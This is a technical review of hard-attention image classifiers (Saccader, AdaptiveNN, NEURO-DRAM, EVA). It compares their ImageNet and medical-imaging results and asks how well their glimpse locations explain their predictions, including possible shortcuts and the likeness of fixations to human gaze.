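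All six glimpses still share one reward, so a useless glimpse gets credit whenever the answer is right. *Hard-Attention for Scalable Image Classification* (Papadopoulos, Korus and Memon, 2021) addressed this with TNet, a glimpse model that also makes a separate prediction from each selected location and uses it to judge that location. Without these separate predictions, TNet's accuracy with one glimpse fell from 73.1 to 65.2 percent. Some of that drop may be due to worse features rather than worse locations, because the separate predictions also train the features.

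### Accuracy on ImageNet

Elsayed and colleagues compared Saccader with DRAM and several simpler policies. Papadopoulos and colleagues report figures for the two trained models. Accuracy here means top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the model's top prediction is correct.

| Glimpses | Saccader | DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.8% | 49.7% |
| 4 | 69.5% | 64.3% |
| 20 | 72.0% | 65.2% |

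With six glimpses, the number used in the last stage of training, Saccader was right 70.3 percent of the time. DRAM reached 67.5 percent with eight glimpses and got worse with more. Saccader kept improving, reaching 72.3 percent with 30 glimpses.

This DRAM was less accurate than it could have been. The best earlier versions included a coarse patch that covered nearly the whole image, which Elsayed and colleagues thought made the model harder to interpret. They therefore limited the classifier's image input to sharp patches of 77 by 77 pixels and the average colour of the wider patches. The location network still received the wider patches themselves. This restriction makes the comparison with Saccader fairer, although the average colour still reveals a little about the scene, and the classifier also received coordinates.

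The simpler policies chose patches for a BagNet like the one Saccader starts from, and Elsayed and colleagues report their accuracy as curves:

- Random locations gave poor accuracy with few glimpses and improved slowly as more glimpses covered more of the photograph.
- Edge-based policies, which pick the patches with the strongest edges, also did poorly. Good fixations are evidently not just the places with the most visual detail.
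- The ordered-score policy picks the patches with the highest class scores, the same ranking that Saccader's selector learns in its second stage. It started well above random but stayed below Saccader and improved slowly, because its patches clustered together.

The gap between Saccader and the ordered-score policy shows that Saccader does more than pick the locations where its classifier responds most strongly. The gap doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from better locations and how much from a better classifier, because the third stage also adjusts Saccader's classifier to the patches it receives.

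A BagNet that averages all 361 patches is more accurate than Saccader with six glimpses. On a sample of 3,906 photographs, Elsayed and colleagues measured accuracies of 72.0 percent for their BagNet, 70.1 for Saccader and 76.7 for ResNet-v2-50, an ordinary network that processes the whole photograph. Saccader also saves no computation, because it runs the representation network over the entire photograph before selecting glimpses. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, it uses about 19.5 billion operations whether it takes two glimpses or 30, compared with 18.4 billion for a BagNet.

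Saccader offers a shorter explanation than the plain BagNet, with six patches instead of 361. The plain BagNet may still be the better choice for someone who mainly wants to know what determined the answer, because it gives the exact share of every patch and has no selector whose choices need explaining.

The best result came from adding a second classifier, a large network called NASNet. Saccader selects six locations on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, and NASNet classifies the corresponding patches from a sharper version of 331 by 331 pixels. This combination reached 75.03 percent top-1 accuracy and 91.19 percent top-5 accuracy. The six patches NASNet processed covered 29.47 percent of the photograph, but Saccader had already processed the whole photograph at the lower resolution to select them.

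Later models have overtaken these 2019 results. TNet reached 74.1 percent with two glimpses and 74.6 with five, more than Saccader's own classifier reached with 30, and with two glimpses it needed only 5.4 billion operations. But TNet also uses a shrunken copy of the whole image. When Papadopoulos and colleagues removed that copy, accuracy fell to 68.0 percent with two glimpses and 71.1 with five, about the same as Saccader's. In 2025, Wang and colleagues presented AdaptiveNN, which matched the accuracy of ordinary whole-image models on seven benchmarks with between a quarter and an eighth of the computation. It also starts with a view of the whole image. Much of the progress since Saccader has therefore come from models that use a view of the whole photograph as well as glimpses.

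### Blanking out the patches

To check whether Saccader's fixations fall on relevant places, Elsayed and colleagues set the pixels in its selected patches to zero and gave the occluded photographs to a separately trained ResNet-v2-50. The ResNet's accuracy fell more when they blanked out Saccader's patches than when they blanked out patches chosen by the other policies. They plotted the results against the area covered, so Saccader's advantage isn't just due to larger blanks.

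This shows that Saccader's patches contain information that matters for the class. Because the ResNet had no part in choosing the patches, the result can't depend on a private code between Saccader's selector and its classifier. But the drop in the ResNet's accuracy is only indirect evidence about Saccader's answers. Suppose Saccader selects a patch showing a tench and the fingers holding it, and recognises the fish by the fingers. Blanking the patch removes both, so the ResNet might fail because the fish is gone, and the test would seem to confirm that Saccader had used the fish.

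Brendel and Bethge blanked the 100 most important squares of 8 by 8 pixels, about 13 percent of a photograph, and measured how confident other networks remained in their leading class. A ResNet-50's confidence fell to between 0.26 and 0.29 when BagNets ranked the squares, but only to between 0.38 and 0.55 when four saliency methods ranked them using the ResNet-50 itself. Patches chosen using one network can thus lower a second network's confidence more than patches chosen using the second network's own heat maps. An occlusion test of this kind finds regions that many networks use as evidence, so success doesn't show that the regions explain one network in particular. Since Saccader starts from a BagNet, it could be expected to do well on such a test.

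Repeating the test on Saccader itself would not be simple either. If the selector ran again on the damaged photograph, it could pick other patches. If the fixations stayed the same, the classifier would receive only blank patches and would fail for a trivial reason. It would be more useful to keep the photograph intact and replace the locations. This would take little compute, because the representation network already computes features for all 361 locations. One could draw thousands of random sets of six locations for each photograph, without changing the classifier, and count how many lead to the same answer. If nearly all did, Saccader's choice of locations would explain little about its answer for that photograph. The published comparison with random locations gives only averages over many photographs, and it uses a BagNet that has not been through Saccader's third stage.

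In the NASNet version, the classifier receives no image content outside the patches, so we don't need an occlusion test to show that its answer depends on them. But the selector that chooses the fixations learned from a different classifier. Saccader may select a patch because its own classifier responded to fingers, while NASNet recognises the fish beside them. Each patch is also 113 pixels wide, more than a third of the photograph's width, and the sequence doesn't show what NASNet used within it. Elsayed and colleagues write that the predictions remain interpretable in this version. The fixations do show where the evidence came from, but they are a weaker guide to what the classifier responded to than in the original Saccader.

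### What the selector's wide view leaves unexplained

Elsayed and colleagues argue that the selector's wide view does not harm interpretability. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion, where they write that the attention network has access to the whole image and that patch selection "remains difficult to interpret".

The conclusion is more accurate, because the wide view seems to matter a great deal for choosing locations. Accuracy fell sharply when Elsayed and colleagues removed the attention network, and they say the network's wider view helps Saccader select better locations. If information from outside the patches improves the answers, an explanation showing only the patches leaves out part of what caused those answers. The experiment doesn't show how large that part is, because removing the attention network also removed millions of parameters.

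Saccader makes it very clear which pixels can reach the answer, which is one of the four questions for any glimpse model. It can also give the exact contribution of each glimpse, which few glimpse models can do. The selector takes in the entire photograph before the first fixation, so asking what it has already seen is unhelpful. The comparisons between policies show that location matters on average when there are few glimpses, but they don't show for which photographs other fixations would change the answer.

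Elsayed and colleagues did not test whether people can predict Saccader's answers from its glimpses, but they did test the model on adversarial examples, which are photographs altered to cause mistakes through changes too small for a person to notice. Changing each colour value by at most 2 steps on a scale of 255 reduced Saccader's accuracy from 70.1 percent to 0.2 percent. A person could not tell the original patches from the altered ones, so if the fixations stayed the same, they would predict the same answer for both. Such photographs are rare outside deliberate attacks, but they show that Saccader's classifier can respond to details within a patch that a person would miss.

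## AdaptiveNN: glimpses after a low-resolution view of the whole image

AdaptiveNN, which Wang and colleagues built at Tsinghua University, starts with a shrunken copy of the image, which takes less compute than Saccader's pass over the entire photograph. Their code page, *AdaptiveNN* (2025), lists the paper as published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The paper presents the model's fixations as a way to interpret its decisions, using pneumonia on chest X-rays as a demonstration. But the model uses the shrunken copy both to choose fixations and to produce its answer, so boxes drawn around the glimpses leave out some of the evidence.

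### From the coarse look to the answer

The main ImageNet version uses DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, and photographs of 288 by 288 pixels. It works as follows:

1. The model shrinks the whole photograph to 112 by 112 pixels and turns it into a grid of features. This grid is its first representation of the image, s₀.
2. A value network uses the grid to predict how much further glimpses would help. If the prediction is no higher than a set threshold, the model stops and answers.
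3. Otherwise, a policy network computes the next fixation. In training, the model samples the location from a bell curve, as RAM does. Afterwards it always uses the centre of the curve.
4. A perception network processes a patch of 112 by 112 pixels at full resolution, which covers 15 percent of the photograph.
5. The model adds the patch's features to the grid, at and around the corresponding position, and returns to step 2.

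It takes at most four glimpses, and the final layers compute the class from the grid. Because each update is an addition, the grid after four glimpses is

s₄ = s₀ + u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄

where each u is the contribution of one glimpse. The coarse look, s₀, is still in the sum when the model answers, but no box represents it.

Information from the coarse look also enters through the glimpses. Before the perception network processes a patch, the model adds the grid's features for that location to the network's input. The layers that produced those features mixed information from across the photograph, so a glimpse at a dog's head can bring in information about the lawn.

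AdaptiveNN receives a shrunken copy of the whole image, so Wang and colleagues' statement that it "never senses the visual environment in its entirety" is true only at full resolution. Changing the lawn outside every box could change the answer even if the fixations stayed the same. Ba and colleagues kept DRAM's overview away from its classifier to prevent this, but AdaptiveNN lets information from the overview reach the classifier.

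### Credit for each improvement

AdaptiveNN learns from the task's ordinary loss, which for classification is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability. Let ℒₜ be the loss after glimpse t, and P(t) the probability that a training sequence ends there. Wang and colleagues prove that the gradient of the expected loss splits into two parts:

∇L = ∇L_rep + ∇L_rl

∇L_rep = E Σ P(t) ∇ℒₜ

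∇L_rl = −E Σ (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T) ∇ log p(lₜ | image, earlier locations), with rₜ = −P(t) ℒₜ

E is an average over images and sampled glimpse sequences, and T is the maximum number of glimpses. The "rep" part is representation learning, which improves the features and the classifier for the glimpses the model took. The "rl" part is reinforcement learning, which makes a location more likely if low losses follow it. If every sequence has the full length, these are the two terms Ba and colleagues derived for DRAM, with the sign reversed. They then replaced the logarithm with a reward of 0 or 1, while AdaptiveNN keeps the loss.

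It also divides the credit more finely. In practice the reward is the change from one step to the next, and improvements further in the future count for less:

credit for glimpse t = Σ γ^(t′−t) (rₜ′ − rₜ′₋₁), for t′ = t to T

The discount γ is 0.5 on ImageNet. Suppose the losses after four glimpses are 1.0, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. Leaving out the constant P(t), the later glimpses earn:

- Glimpse 2: 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4
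- Glimpse 3: 0.6
- Glimpse 4: 0

RAM would have given all the glimpses the same reward. AdaptiveNN gives the fourth glimpse no reward because it improved nothing. The value network's prediction serves as the baseline, so training will discourage that glimpse if the network had predicted a gain. AdaptiveNN's sequences should therefore contain fewer fixations that were rewarded only because the final answer was right.

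The same rule affects what the fixations mean, because it credits a location for lowering the loss that remains after the coarse look and the earlier glimpses. A glimpse at evidence the coarse look has already picked up lowers that loss only a little, however much the answer depends on that evidence, so the boxes tend to mark what the coarse look missed.

### When the model stops

Unlike the original RAM, AdaptiveNN can stop early, which it does when the predicted gain from further glimpses falls to the threshold. The prediction is informative. At the first decision, the average loss was 0.26 for images with a predicted gain close to zero and 1.58 for those with a predicted gain of 0.75. With average computation held at 2.01 billion operations per image, accuracy was 79.9 percent when the images with the largest predicted gains got the extra glimpses, 77.0 percent when random images did,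 and 75.2 percent when the images with the smallest predicted gains did.

However, Wang and colleagues set the threshold from outside the model. They choose a computing budget and search for the thresholds that give the best accuracy within it, so the same trained network can take many glimpses or few. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet photographs that received each number of glimpses.

| Average operations per image | No glimpse | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
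|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 billion | 91.2 | 8.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2.91 billion | 14.3 | 48.1 | 14.7 | 16.4 | 6.5 |
| 5.25 billion | 2.8 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 20.5 | 65.3 |

On the smallest budget, the model gives more than nine in ten answers without taking a glimpse, and its accuracy is still 75.7 percent. A single glimpse might mean that the photograph was easy or that computing time was limited. Someone inspecting the model therefore needs the threshold and the predicted gain as well as the glimpse locations.

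The share of photographs that get a given number of glimpses also varies between training runs. At 4.61 billion operations, an average of 22 percent of photographs got exactly three glimpses, with a standard deviation of 19 points over five runs. Accuracy at similar budgets varied by only about 0.1 points. Different stopping patterns evidently work about equally well, so the difference between a third glimpse and a fourth means little.

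### How much the fixations matter on ImageNet

To compare fixation policies, Wang and colleagues trained classifiers only on the features from the glimpses, without giving them the coarse look directly. These are the accuracies with DeiT-S, in percent:

| Policy | 1 glimpse | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.5 | 77.0 | 78.5 | 79.4 |
| Centre, then corners | 76.4 | 78.2 | 79.5 | 80.3 |
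| Grad-CAM | 76.7 | 79.0 | 79.8 | 80.4 |
| Grad-CAM with peaks fitted | 77.0 | 79.6 | 80.4 | 80.9 |
| Spatial transformer | 75.8 | 77.5 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| AdaptiveNN's learned policy | 78.2 | 80.4 | 81.3 | 81.8 |

The learned policy has the highest accuracy in every column. It beats random locations by 4.7 points with one glimpse and by 2.4 points with four, when the random patches cover more of the photograph. But random locations are an easy baseline to beat on ImageNet, because photographers usually put the object near the middle. Using one patch at the centre of every photograph recovers 2.9 of the 4.7 points. Adapting the location to the individual photograph adds at most a point or two of accuracy beyond that.

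The two Grad-CAM rows show results for fixations chosen from heat maps of the low-resolution view. With four glimpses, plain Grad-CAM does no better than looking at the centre and corners. This is a practical reason to prefer learned fixations to heat maps, but a heat map could correctly explain the model's answer from the low-resolution view and still be a poor guide to what a sharper patch would add.

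Accuracy in the random row is surprisingly high, at 73.5 percent across 1,000 classes, given that a random patch contains only 15 percent of the photograph and often misses much of the object. This may be partly because the perception network receives features from the coarse look along with each patch. Wang and colleagues don't mention switching this off for the comparison. If they left it on, even the "glimpses only" classifiers had indirect access to the whole photograph, and the table would understate how much the choice of location matters to a model that sees only patches.

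For the complete model, which does pass the coarse look to its classifier, the accuracies are:

- Coarse look alone: 74.2 percent
- One glimpse: 79.6 percent
- Two glimpses: 81.0 percent
- Three glimpses: 81.8 percent
- Four glimpses: 82.2 percent

Four glimpses raise ImageNet accuracy from 74.2 to 82.2 percent, which is a large gain. But the model must be right both with no glimpses and with all four on at least 56.4 percent of photographs (74.2 + 82.2 − 100). On those photographs, the boxes may sit on an animal's head, but the model would have given the same correct answer without them.

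AdaptiveNN relies heavily on the low-resolution view even for tasks that seem to need fine detail. On the 120 dog breeds that Sermanet and colleagues had used, it was right 84.4 percent of the time at 1.25 billion operations per image and 91.1 percent at 3.50 billion. The low-resolution view takes about 1.1 billion operations and each glimpse about 1.2 billion, so an average of 1.25 billion allows roughly one glimpse for every seven images. At that setting, the model must have identified the breed in most images from the low-resolution view alone.

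AdaptiveNN can answer at any step, so anyone running it can separate the evidence from the coarse look and the glimpses by recording the class probabilities after the coarse look and after each glimpse. If the probability of "beagle" is 0.93 before the first glimpse and 0.95 after the last, the glimpse locations explain very little of the prediction. If it rises from 0.20 to 0.95 at the second glimpse, that glimpse supplied important information, though possibly in combination with the blurred background.

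### Tasks where the evidence is small

The low-resolution view is much less useful when the relevant object is tiny. Wang and colleagues tested this on photographs taken from moving cars in Sweden. The task was to decide whether a photograph showed a speed-limit sign and, if so, which one. The photographs measure 960 by 1,280 pixels, and the low-resolution view shrinks them to 192 by 192. A sign 30 pixels wide would shrink to about 5 by 6 pixels, too small to read its number. The model takes up to two glimpses, each covering 3 percent of the scene.

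AdaptiveNN reached 91.5 percent accuracy with 3.1 billion operations per image, while a ResNet-50 that processed the scene at 960 by 960 pixels reached 90.2 percent with 75.9 billion. In the published examples, the glimpses land on signs, and when one misses, the next tends to correct it. The box marking a glimpse is fairly good evidence here of where the predicted speed limit came from, because the model had no other sharp view of the number. The low-resolution view could still show the kind of road, which makes some speed limits more likely than others, and the paper gives no accuracy for that view alone on this task.

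In a second test, each image contained six to ten handwritten digits on a black background, and the model had to locate certain ones, such as the 3 and the 7. An attempt counted as a success only if the model found every requested digit. The low-resolution view shrinks a digit 28 pixels wide to about 5 pixels, and Wang and colleagues did not use features from that view to produce the final answer.

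| Digits to find | AdaptiveNN | DRAM | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.2% | 20.3% | 16.4% |
| 2 | 93.3% | 19.6% | – |
| 3 | 90.7% | 19.1% | – |
| 5 | 87.0% | 18.9% | – |

All three models were of similar size, and Wang and colleagues tuned them in the same way. AdaptiveNN learned to cover two neighbouring digits with one glimpse. The models learned from the positions of the requested digits, and a penalty discouraged glimpses that contained only black. The test therefore shows that AdaptiveNN's policy can search far better than the older ones when the training signal contains locations, but not that class labels are enough to teach the same skill.

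The coarse look alone is also not enough in a simulated robot task, where a language model controls an arm and has to carry out five written instructions in a row. With only that look, the robot completed the first instruction 96.0 percent of the time and all five 48.4 percent. Two glimpses per action raised these figures to 97.3 and 64.1 percent. Most single actions evidently don't need sharp detail, but small errors add up over a long sequence.

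### Comparisons with people

Wang and colleagues also compared AdaptiveNN's fixations with human gaze, using SALICON, a collection of images with estimated gaze points from about 60 online participants each. The participants had viewed each image freely for five seconds. AdaptiveNN had trained on ImageNet and never on SALICON, and it took three glimpses per image. The comparison measures p, the share of the participants' gaze points that fall inside the boxes:

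human-like score = (p for the model − p for random boxes) / (p for one person's boxes − p for random boxes)

Random boxes score 0, and boxes placed according to a single participant's gaze score 1. AdaptiveNN scored 1.09 on the collection's 10,000-image part and 1.11 on its 5,000-image part. Grad-CAM with fitted peaks scored 0.44 and 0.48, and the centre-and-corners policy scored about 0.1.

A model can score above 1 without being more humanlike than a person. One person's gaze includes quirks, such as a glance at a lamp that nobody else looked at, which lower its overlap with other people's. A policy that always picked the three most popular spots would score above 1, although few people would look at exactly those three.

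In a second comparison, 39 judges saw pairs of image sets with boxes and had to pick the machine's set. They were right 51.2 percent of the time when the machine's boxes came from AdaptiveNN and 79.8 percent when they were random. When both sets were human, they picked the set the experimenters had designated as the machine's 49.3 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues sampled the "human" boxes from the combined gaze map of all the participants, not from any one person's gaze sequence. This sampling removes the order and rhythm that might distinguish a person from a model.

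The judges did no better when they compared volunteers' difficulty ratings with AdaptiveNN's predicted gains, identifying the machine 49.9 percent of the time. Ten volunteers had rated how hard images in six ImageNet categories were to classify. The correlation between their ratings and the predicted gains ranged from 0.54 for snowploughs to 0.81 for monarch butterflies. All of these results bear on whether the model's behaviour is plausible, but even a perfect match with human gaze would not show what its answers depend on.

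### Pneumonia on chest X-rays

Wang and colleagues trained AdaptiveNN on about 85 percent of a public collection of 30,000 chest X-rays, using only labels for whether pneumonia was present. Eighteen radiologists from 16 institutions had also drawn boxes around opacities, cloudy areas that are signs of the disease, but the model did not receive these boxes in training. It detected pneumonia significantly better than an ordinary network of the same type, and the paper reports that its fixations "align closely" with the radiologists' boxes.

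The evidence for that alignment is a set of example X-rays. Neither the text nor the tables give the share of fixations that fall inside a radiologist's box, although the collection contains the data needed to calculate it. Jaheen's mammography study reports a figure of this kind, the share of images in which the peak of a heat map fell on or very near the cancer.

The figure would also need a baseline. Opacities can fill much of a lung, and the lungs fill much of a chest X-ray, so a box placed in the middle of either lung would often overlap an opacity by chance. A fair baseline would be boxes of the same size placed randomly within the lungs, or the model's average fixations applied to every patient. If AdaptiveNN beat both, its policy would have learned to find the disease in the individual patient and not just to look at lungs.

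Even then, the overlap would show where the model looked, but not whether its diagnosis depended on what it saw there. A large opacity is likely to still be visible at low resolution, so the model could detect the pneumonia from the first view of the whole image alone. The paper doesn't report how well the model diagnoses X-rays before its first glimpse.

### NEURO-DRAM and the clinical record

*NEURO-DRAM* (Wood, Cole and Booth, 2019), an earlier medical model, has a stricter design, with no low-resolution view of the whole scan. It adapts DRAM to three-dimensional brain scans to tell patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. The model takes six glimpses, each a cube of 40 by 40 by 40 points, which together cover less than a tenth of the scan. Instead of DRAM's low-resolution overview, its context network receives the person's clinical record, including age, education, a genetic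 risk factor and scores on memory and dementia tests.

Such a record can nearly reveal the diagnosis. Wood and colleagues found that if the classifier had access to it, the model could make its decision from the record without using the scan. They therefore copied DRAM's separation between choosing locations and classifying. The record sets the starting state of the upper recurrent layer, which chooses locations, while the classifier uses only the lower layer.

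NEURO-DRAM was 98.5 percent accurate on 70 test scans, or one mistake, while a convolutional network given the whole scan was 87.5 percent accurate. On 230 scans from a separate collection, NEURO-DRAM missed one of the 100 patients and misclassified none of the 130 healthy people, while the convolutional network's accuracy fell to 71.3 percent. NEURO-DRAM's glimpses went first to the inner part of the temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus, and then back towards the parietal lobe. Both regions shrink in Alzheimer's disease, and radiologists use them in diagnosis.

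As with the X-rays, the evidence for a match with known anatomy comes from examples, with paths shown for three people and first glimpses for three. Wood and colleagues had also aligned every brain to a standard template, so the hippocampus was at nearly the same coordinates in every scan. The model could therefore reach it by following a fixed route, without finding anything in the individual patient. Such a route would still show which regions are informative on average, but it would be weaker evidence of why a particular patient received a diagnosis. Wood and colleagues suggest using the paths to look for signs of less well understood disorders.

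As in DRAM, the record and the classifier aren't fully separate, because the record can still influence the classifier through the glimpse coordinates. Wood and colleagues confirmed that the classifier's error signal can't reach the context network, but the reward for a correct diagnosis can, so training could still lead the network to encode information for the classifier in the glimpse locations.

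When they blanked the scans and left only the clinical record, accuracy fell to 54 percent, about chance. This rules out a direct shortcut but may not rule out one through the glimpse locations. The model multiplies each glimpse's image features by its location features, so if a blank cube produces image features near zero, the test removes the location information along with the scan. Results on the second collection don't rule out this shortcut either. Many of its clinical records were incomplete, so Wood and colleagues filled the gaps from the most similar person in the first collection, judging similarity partly by a dementia rating. Most of the borrowed entries therefore probably came from someone with the same diagnosis.

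None of this shows that NEURO-DRAM used such a code, and better glimpses may explain its whole advantage. A direct test would keep each scan intact and swap in another person's clinical record. If the diagnoses followed the record and not the scan, the model would be using the shortcut.

### Would glimpses expose a hospital marker?

A more familiar worry is that a model may use a shortcut within the image. Suppose hospital A prints a small letter in the corner of its X-rays and treats many more pneumonia patients than hospital B. A classifier could then do well by detecting the letter. One might hope that if a glimpse model used this shortcut, it would place a box on the corner and so make the shortcut visible.

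That hope is reasonable if the classifier receives only the glimpses and the letter is too small to show up anywhere else. The model would then have to take a glimpse at the corner to use the letter, and a radiologist would notice that glimpse at once.

In AdaptiveNN, the same letter could affect the prediction without a glimpse landing on it. Suppose the letter appears as a bright speck in the low-resolution view. Without information from the speck or the lungs, the model would give pneumonia a probability of 0.50, and the speck raises this to 0.80. The correct answer is pneumonia, so the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22. A glimpse at the letter would add nothing, because the model already has that information. A glimpse at a cloudy patch in the lung raises the probability to 0.85 and lowers the loss to 0.16, so training favours the lung. The glimpse lands where a radiologist would want it to,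 although the letter lowered the loss by 0.47 and the lung by only 0.06.

Other shortcuts aren't confined to one part of the image. If one hospital's machine produces slightly brighter images, every glimpse contains the clue, so a box on the lung would look the same whether the model used the opacity or the brightness.

No published study appears to have added a marker to medical images, or removed one, to test whether a glimpse model's fixations reveal it. The nearest evidence is the clinical-record shortcut that Wood and colleagues noticed and tried to block, but that shortcut was not in the image. The experiment would be easy to run on AdaptiveNN. One could add the letter to most of the pneumonia images in the training set, then test the trained model on pairs of X-rays that differ only in the letter, recording the fixations and the probability of pneumonia at every step. If the probability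 jumped after the coarse look while the boxes stayed on the lungs, the model would have used the marker without its fixations showing it.

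## EVA: glimpses compared with human gaze

A box on the lung reassures radiologists because they would look there themselves. Pan and colleagues, who presented EVA in March 2026, made this kind of resemblance to human gaze a design goal and treat it as part of interpretability. They argue that users can relate EVA's decisions to "a human-understandable sequence of glimpses". EVA is trained without gaze data and learns from class labels in much the same way as RAM.

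### Fovea, spread and gate

EVA takes 12 glimpses of each 32-by-32-pixel photograph in CIFAR-10. Each glimpse combines a sharp crop of 8 by 8 pixels, the fovea, with a coarse crop of 16 by 16, the periphery. A small convolutional network (CNN) processes the fovea, and a simpler encoder processes the periphery. Twelve foveal crops would cover 75 percent of the photograph if none overlapped, and each periphery covers up to a quarter of it, so EVA can cover most of the photograph before classifying it.

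Like RAM, EVA draws each fixation from a bell curve, but it adjusts the curve's width σ as it goes:

σ = σ_min + (σ_max − σ_min) × tanh(α × u)

Here α is a constant, and u is the gap between a short-term and a long-term average of the model's prediction error. As u grows, tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so a sudden change in the error widens the search. In training, the error comes from the correct label. At test time there is no label, so EVA uses changes in its own predictions from glimpse to glimpse instead. If EVA settles on a wrong answer, the two averages converge and the search narrows, just as it would for a right answer, so a tight cluster of fixations doesn't show that the answer is correct.

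EVA keeps sampling at random after training, so separate runs on the same photograph can produce different glimpse sequences. In an example from the paper, one run ends with the correct answer, "airplane", and another run on the same image ends with "dog". Anyone inspecting an answer needs the sequence from the run that produced it.

The gate sits between the lower recurrent layer, which sets the fixations, and the upper one, which gives the label. Its values range from 0, where a new glimpse has much more effect on the upper layer, to 1, where that layer mostly keeps its earlier state. Two fixations that look alike in a plot may therefore have influenced the label very differently, so a useful record would include the gate values.

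### Measuring likeness to human gaze

*Gaze-Guided Learning* (Li, Xue and Su, 2025) provides the human data. Twenty people wearing a virtual-reality headset viewed the CIFAR-10 photographs for five seconds each. A neural network had enlarged the images to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so people could examine detail that EVA's input doesn't contain. Pan and colleagues reduced each gaze recording to 12 fixations.

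Two of the measures are enough to show the main difficulty. Dynamic time warping (DTW) matches the model's fixations to the person's in order, allowing one sequence to lag behind the other, and adds up the distances between matched fixations, so lower is better. Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) takes a map of where people looked, scaled to average 0, and averages its values at the model's fixations, so higher is better.

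People tend to look at the middle of a picture, and CIFAR-10's objects are usually there too. Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths*, tested a policy that fixates the exact centre 12 times. EVA's own figures stand beside it here:

| Fixations | DTW | NSS |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own sequence | 0.003 | 6.052 |
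| Always the centre | 702 | 1.145 |
| EVA | 856 | 0.481 |
| Always one corner | 2,024 | −0.053 |

A policy that never moves is closer to human gaze than EVA on both measures. Pan and colleagues therefore built a corrected score, the Gaze Consistency Score, from DTW, NSS, ScanMatch and AUC. They rescale each measure so that the corner policy gets 0 and the person's own sequence gets 1, then subtract the centre policy's result. They average the four differences and add a bonus of up to 0.1 for human-like movement, based on features such as path length and the area covered.

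EVA's corrected score is 0.064, but it is positive only because of the movement bonus. With the published reference values, EVA's differences from the centre policy are about −0.08 for DTW, −0.11 for NSS, +0.02 for ScanMatch and +0.09 for AUC. These average −0.02, so the bonus must add about 0.08. Pan and colleagues write that the score rewards a model only if it beats the centre baseline and also moves compatibly. But the formula adds the two parts, so a large enough movement bonus can offset a result below the baseline.

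This calculation assumes that both papers used the same reference values, which may not be exactly true. EVA's result for its predecessor, MRAM, would need a bonus of 0.118, more than the formula allows. Very similar versions of MRAM, with nearly the same accuracy, also scored 0.029 in the earlier paper and 0.057 in the later one. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between models are therefore hard to interpret, especially since the EVA experiments used a single random seed.

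The top of the scale is an unusual choice too, because it compares a person's sequence with itself. Two people looking at the same photograph would not match perfectly, and the score gives no idea how closely they would. (The AdaptiveNN comparison did use one person's agreement with others as its reference.)

### Does accuracy cost human-likeness?

Pan and colleagues describe an "alignment tax": as a glimpse model becomes more accurate, its fixations tend to become less human-like. Their explanation is that a strong feature extractor can recognise an airplane from almost any part of it. Many locations therefore earn the same reward, and training does little to favour one over another. The policy may then stop searching, which makes its fixations less informative about the evidence the model uses.

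These are the CIFAR-10 results, including versions of EVA with parts removed:

| Model | Accuracy | DTW | NSS | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA | 79.77% | 856 | 0.481 | 0.064 |
| EVA-Mobile, pretrained extractor | 76.14% | 825 | 0.786 | 0.080 |
| Saccader | 77.80% | 928 | 0.277 | −0.001 |
| RAM, fovea only | 62.27% | 1,177 | 0.228 | −0.041 |
| MRAM, fovea and periphery | 58.24% | 945 | 0.315 | 0.057 |
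| EVA without the CNN | 62.41% | 800 | 0.511 | 0.057 |
| EVA with the CNN only | 69.99% | 1,020 | 0.264 | −0.023 |
| EVA without the gate | 78.96% | 864 | 0.391 | 0.026 |
| EVA without spread control | 75.14% | 894 | 0.386 | 0.032 |

The best evidence for the trade-off comes from comparing MRAM with the CNN-only version, which has neither the gate nor the spread control. The CNN-only version is almost 12 points more accurate than MRAM, but its corrected score is 0.080 lower.

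Other rows in the table don't fit a trade-off between accuracy and human-likeness. The CNN-only version is worse than the full EVA on both. Removing the CNN from the full model lowers accuracy by 17 points and slightly lowers the corrected score, although DTW and NSS improve. The gate and the spread control each raise both accuracy and human-likeness. EVA-Mobile, whose extractor is pretrained, has the best corrected score in the table. Across all 16 hard-attention variants that Pan and colleagues list, the correlation between accuracy and corrected score is about 0.1, but a general trade-off would make it clearly negative.

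A more cautious reading is that a strong extractor can spoil the fixation policy when nothing else in the model keeps it exploring. Pan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their earlier paper, where accuracy and human-likeness rose together modestly but different settings were best for each. The most human-like version was 58.5 percent accurate, compared with 65.3 percent for the most accurate version. Even in the most human-like version, the fixation path was less than half as long as people's.

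The order of Saccader's patches doesn't affect its answer, so Pan and colleagues sorted them by score to create the sequence used in the table. A poor match with the order of human fixations is therefore weak evidence about the model. The accuracies are also modest for CIFAR-10. EVA beats the whole-image ResNet-18 in the same experiment, at 78.00 percent, but the whole-image network in Rangrej and Clark's study was about 90 percent accurate.

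On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, EVA classified 65.86 percent of images correctly and the pretrained EVA-Mobile 71.92 percent. Saccader reached 75.9 percent with about four times EVA-Mobile's computation. A pretrained MobileNet that processed the whole image had the highest accuracy, 80.36 percent, with a quarter of EVA-Mobile's computation. This experiment didn't include a comparison with human gaze.

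The last test used COCO-Search18, which records people's eye movements while they look for a named object. Pan and colleagues trained EVA-Mobile to classify COCO photographs and compared its fixations with those of the searchers. EVA-Mobile had a DTW of 280 and an NSS of 0.307 with a pretrained extractor, compared with 513 and −0.074 when trained from scratch. It was also 10 points less accurate at classification when trained from scratch. The stronger extractor therefore made the fixations more human-like, the opposite of the proposed trade-off. The results include no centre-only baseline, so some of the similarity may again come from fixating near the middle of the image.

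Studies of ordinary networks suggest that any trade-off depends on how the model is trained. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) found a trade-off between accuracy and agreement with people across 84 ImageNet networks, then described a training method that improved both. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) compared networks with the primate visual cortex. Resemblance rose with accuracy among the less accurate networks and fell only among the more accurate ones.

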